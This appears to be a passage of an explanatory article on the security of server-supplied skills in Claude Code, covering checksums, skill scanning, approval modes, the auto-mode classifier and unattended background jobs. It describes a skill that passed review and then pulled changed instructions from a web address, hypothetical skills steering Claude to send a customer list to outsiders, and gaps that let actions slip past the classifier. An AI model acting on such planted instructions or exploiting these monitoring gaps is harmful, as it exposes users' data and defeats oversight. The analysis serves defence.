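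Claude can put the user's policy first only if it knows the policy. In Claude Code, the shop can write its £100 limit into `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude reads in every session. If it doesn't, Claude may see only the payments company's advice.

The standard also can't make hosts follow good practice. According to Model Context Protocol, the working group's charter allows it to document patterns but not to require specific client behaviour. The toolkit maker mcp-use likewise lets the host decide when a skill becomes active. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues more broadly that the July protocol moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. The same skill text from the same server may therefore load silently in one application and only after a question in another.

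In June, the Agentic AI Foundation listed the working group's open questions, including whether a host should trust a server's skill automatically and whether a company's administrators should be able to approve, block or pin particular skills. Pinning a skill keeps it on one version until somebody chooses to change it. This would protect the shop's staff from a hijacked server, but it would also leave them with the old refund limit until an administrator approved the new one.

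### What a checksum proves

A matching checksum proves that a file is the one the server listed, not that its text is safe. An attacker who controls the server can replace `SKILL.md` and publish a matching manifest, and every check will pass.

Checksums do help by ending the user's approval when a skill's files change. That protection has a gap, because the manifest covers only the skill's own files:

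| What changes | Does the manifest change? | Does the old approval still apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text of `SKILL.md` or a supporting file | Yes | No |
| A web page that `SKILL.md` tells Claude to read | No | Yes |
| The text that one of the server's tools returns | No | Yes |

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reports that a security firm exploited the gap in the second row in June 2026. The firm wrote a harmless-looking skill that sent the agent to a web address for the rest of its instructions, then got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. Reviewers examined the skill file and it passed every check, but the firm then changed the instructions at the web address. Hoppe traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub, but warns that some of the account comes only from the firm, which sells security products.

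People installed that skill, so its author needed the link to change the instructions after review. The owner of an MCP server can edit the skill directly. But if the host asks for approval again after every edit, a dishonest owner has a reason to use a link, because the linked instructions can change while the approved file stays the same.

In manual mode, Claude Code also asks the user before Claude fetches a web page, unless the page is on one of a built-in set of documentation sites. If the user picks "don't ask again", the permission permanently covers the whole domain for that code repository, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A user who chose this option when a page was harmless may therefore not be asked again after the page changes.

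The third row of the table also matters for honest developers. If a skill has Claude call a tool to get the current user's rules, the checksum covers the skill but not those rules.

### How much scanning can find

Some companies scan skills before they let agents use them. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's free scanner over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Of these, 61 were skills and commands from a plugin catalogue that their company had not installed. The scanner reported 276 problems that it rated high or critical, not counting thousands of repeats of one rule. Alfred and Bob then checked all 276 by hand:

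| Result | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious | 0 |
| Accurate, but not malicious | 7 |
| False alarms | 269 |

Three of the seven accurate findings were broad settings that the company had chosen on purpose. The other four were in two of its own older skills, which still contained instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and keys directly. Many of the false alarms came from documentation and test files, and some came from skills that included a typical attack as an example of what the agent should ignore.

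The study is a poor basis for estimating how many public skills are harmful, because its sample covers only one company's own setup and one plugin catalogue. It is more useful as a warning about other surveys. The scanner reported 276 serious problems in 107 packages, but treating that count as a measure of harmful skills would have been badly wrong. Before a survey reports a rate of "vulnerable" skills, somebody needs to read at least a sample of the findings.

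Alfred and Bob also planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner blocked nine. Ten is too few to give a reliable detection rate, and real attackers can test their skills against a free scanner until they pass. But scanning one skill took only about 3.5 seconds, so a host could scan a served skill every time its manifest changed. Scanning still wouldn't catch a web page that changed later, or a refund rule that conflicted with the shop's.

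### When Claude Code asks

Claude Code has several settings that decide what happens when Claude wants to load a server's skill. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Cornelißen summarises the settings from Anthropic's documentation:

| Setting | What happens when Claude loads the skill |
| --- | --- |
| Auto mode | The classifier decides, and the user sees no question. |
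| Manual mode, or the mode that accepts file edits | Claude Code asks. "Allow this version" lasts until the server changes the skill's files. |
| An "ask" rule for the server | Claude Code asks every time, even in auto mode. |
| "Restrict to Ask", which an organisation sets for a connector | Claude Code asks every time, even in auto mode. |

The first row will apply to most users. Anthropic made auto mode the default for sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code on every plan from version 2.1.283. Server-supplied skills need version 2.1.331 or later, so every version that can load them starts in auto mode unless a setting or the choice of model prevents it. Sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in manual mode instead.

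An ask rule is stricter than "Allow this version" because it prompts the user on every use, even when nothing has changed. But it gives users many more chances to click "yes" without reading. Cornelißen recommends ask rules for skills from third-party servers, at least until it is clear what those servers supply.

Similar approval settings can have different effects. Hartherz (2026) warned in *Claude*, a developer's note from July, that a connector tool the user has set to "Needs approval" runs in auto mode without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a tool that an organisation has set to "ask" does trigger a prompt, as long as the setting reaches that session. Administrators should test either setting before relying on it.

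Tool permissions matter as much as skill permissions, because a bad instruction usually does harm only when Claude acts on it. The shop can mark `issue_refund` as requiring user interaction. Claude Code then shows the user every call to it, even in auto mode, no matter which skill led Claude to make the call. This protects the shop from the payments company's skill, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a dishonest server, which can leave its own tools unmarked.

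An organisation can also write instructions for the classifier, but according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an employee's own "allow" entry can override an organisation's "soft deny" entry. A rule under `permissions.deny` in the organisation's managed settings blocks the action before the classifier sees it, and employees can't override it.

### Anthropic's case for the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that letting a model decide on permission requests is safer than asking a person. It starts from the finding that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve dangerous ones, and Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment.

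A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

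| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

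People may be more careful with their own files than with a vendor's test environment, so the 13.6 per cent may be too low for real work. But the gap is so large that this is unlikely to reverse the result. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on the user when prompts are frequent and each concerns a single command.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

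The classifier does much worse on less obvious cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier because Claude made the change by editing a file, which auto mode often allows without review. The test dates from the spring, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. During that work, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This improvement against deliberate attacks may not carry over to ambiguous requests, and a skill that conflicts with company policy is more like an ambiguous request than an attack.

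### Loading a skill is a different decision

None of the tests in Anthropic's August article measured whether the classifier should let Claude load a skill. The experiment with the 1,053 testers was about commands. A command that deletes a database, for example, is dangerous in itself, and the classifier can judge it just before it runs. A skill may be several pages long and have no effect until Claude acts on it, perhaps much later.

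The argument that users tire of approval requests is also weaker here, because in manual mode Claude Code asks about a skill once per version, not dozens of times a day. Users also seem to treat different requests differently. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably mean that the user wanted another approach, not that the plan was dangerous, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex. However, reading a skill takes longer than reading a command, and few users may bother. Testing this would take an experiment like Anthropic's, with harmful skills in place of the commands.

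Anthropic commissioned a related test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which tried 72 attacks ten times each through a set of MCP tools for controlling a browser. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This was mostly due to the models rather than auto mode, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded even with Claude Code's permission checks turned off.

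In those attacks, the harmful instructions were in places where Claude should not take orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defence, one that scans what Claude reads and another that reviews what it does. The first layer can detect malicious instructions more easily in a web page about kettles, where any instruction to an AI is suspicious, than in a skill, which consists of such instructions. Alfred and Bob's scanner worked differently, but its 269 false alarms show how hard it can be to separate ordinary instructions from malicious ones.

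It's also unclear how much of a skill the classifier reads before deciding. According to Anthropic's documentation from before the launch, the classifier sees the user's messages, the contents of `CLAUDE.md` and most tool calls. Claude Code removes tool results so that hostile text in them can't manipulate the classifier. If it removes the text of served skills for the same reason, the classifier decides whether to load a skill without reading it.

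The second layer still applies after the skill has loaded. If the discount service's skill told Claude to send it the customer list, the classifier could block that call, because the user never asked for it and the classifier's default block list includes sending sensitive data to outsiders. The classifier is much less likely to catch a refund that breaks shop policy, because the default list is mostly about code, cloud systems and secrets and doesn't mention refunds, and here the user did ask for one. The £100 limit in `CLAUDE.md` would help, as the classifier reads that file too. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review sensitive operations themselves.

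### Jobs that run while nobody watches

Background tasks make it harder to see what happens after an approval. When Claude calls `refund_batch`, the classifier or the user can review the call before it leaves Claude Code. Neither reviews the four hundred payments that follow, because the shop's server makes them. The same is true of an ordinary call, but a task can last for hours, and Cornelißen notes that a server can use one to run its own AI agent. Claude Code's rules don't cover what that agent does on the server.

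The user may also be away when the job ends. If Claude is idle, it starts working on the result without waiting for a message, so text from the server can trigger new actions before the user returns. Claude Code still applies its permission settings to those actions. If the classifier blocks three in a row, an interactive session goes back to asking the user, and the work waits until someone answers. An unattended run with no way to ask skips the blocked action and continues.

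Cancelling a job may not restore control either. The server can carry on with the refunds after Claude Code has stopped tracking them.

A server can pause a task to ask for approval. *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* (Smith, 2026) counts this among the main gains of the release for companies that build tools. But the server controls whether a question appears and what it says. Claude Code's own permission prompt shows what Claude is about to do, whereas a server's question includes only what the server's developer chose to mention. For example, "Refund 400 customers for the recalled kettle?" omits the total, which is £18,000 at £45 each. A dishonest developer could build a server that describes one action and carries out another, and the host would have no way to compare them.

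An honest shop can put the refund total in the question and have the manager type it before the refunds start, much as GitHub has users type a repository's name before deleting it. This would help if people approve a server's questions as readily as they approve ordinary prompts.

An unattended run can also fail to load a skill it needs. Claude Code's non-interactive runs start in manual mode by default and deny any action that needs approval, unless it was approved in advance. If the shop had pre-approved `issue_refund` for a nightly job but not the loading of `refund-processing`, Claude could issue refunds without having read the rules for them. The shop can avoid this by approving both and testing the job first. It should also make `issue_refund` itself reject any payment above £100 that lacks a manager's approval, because that check works whichever instructions Claude has read.
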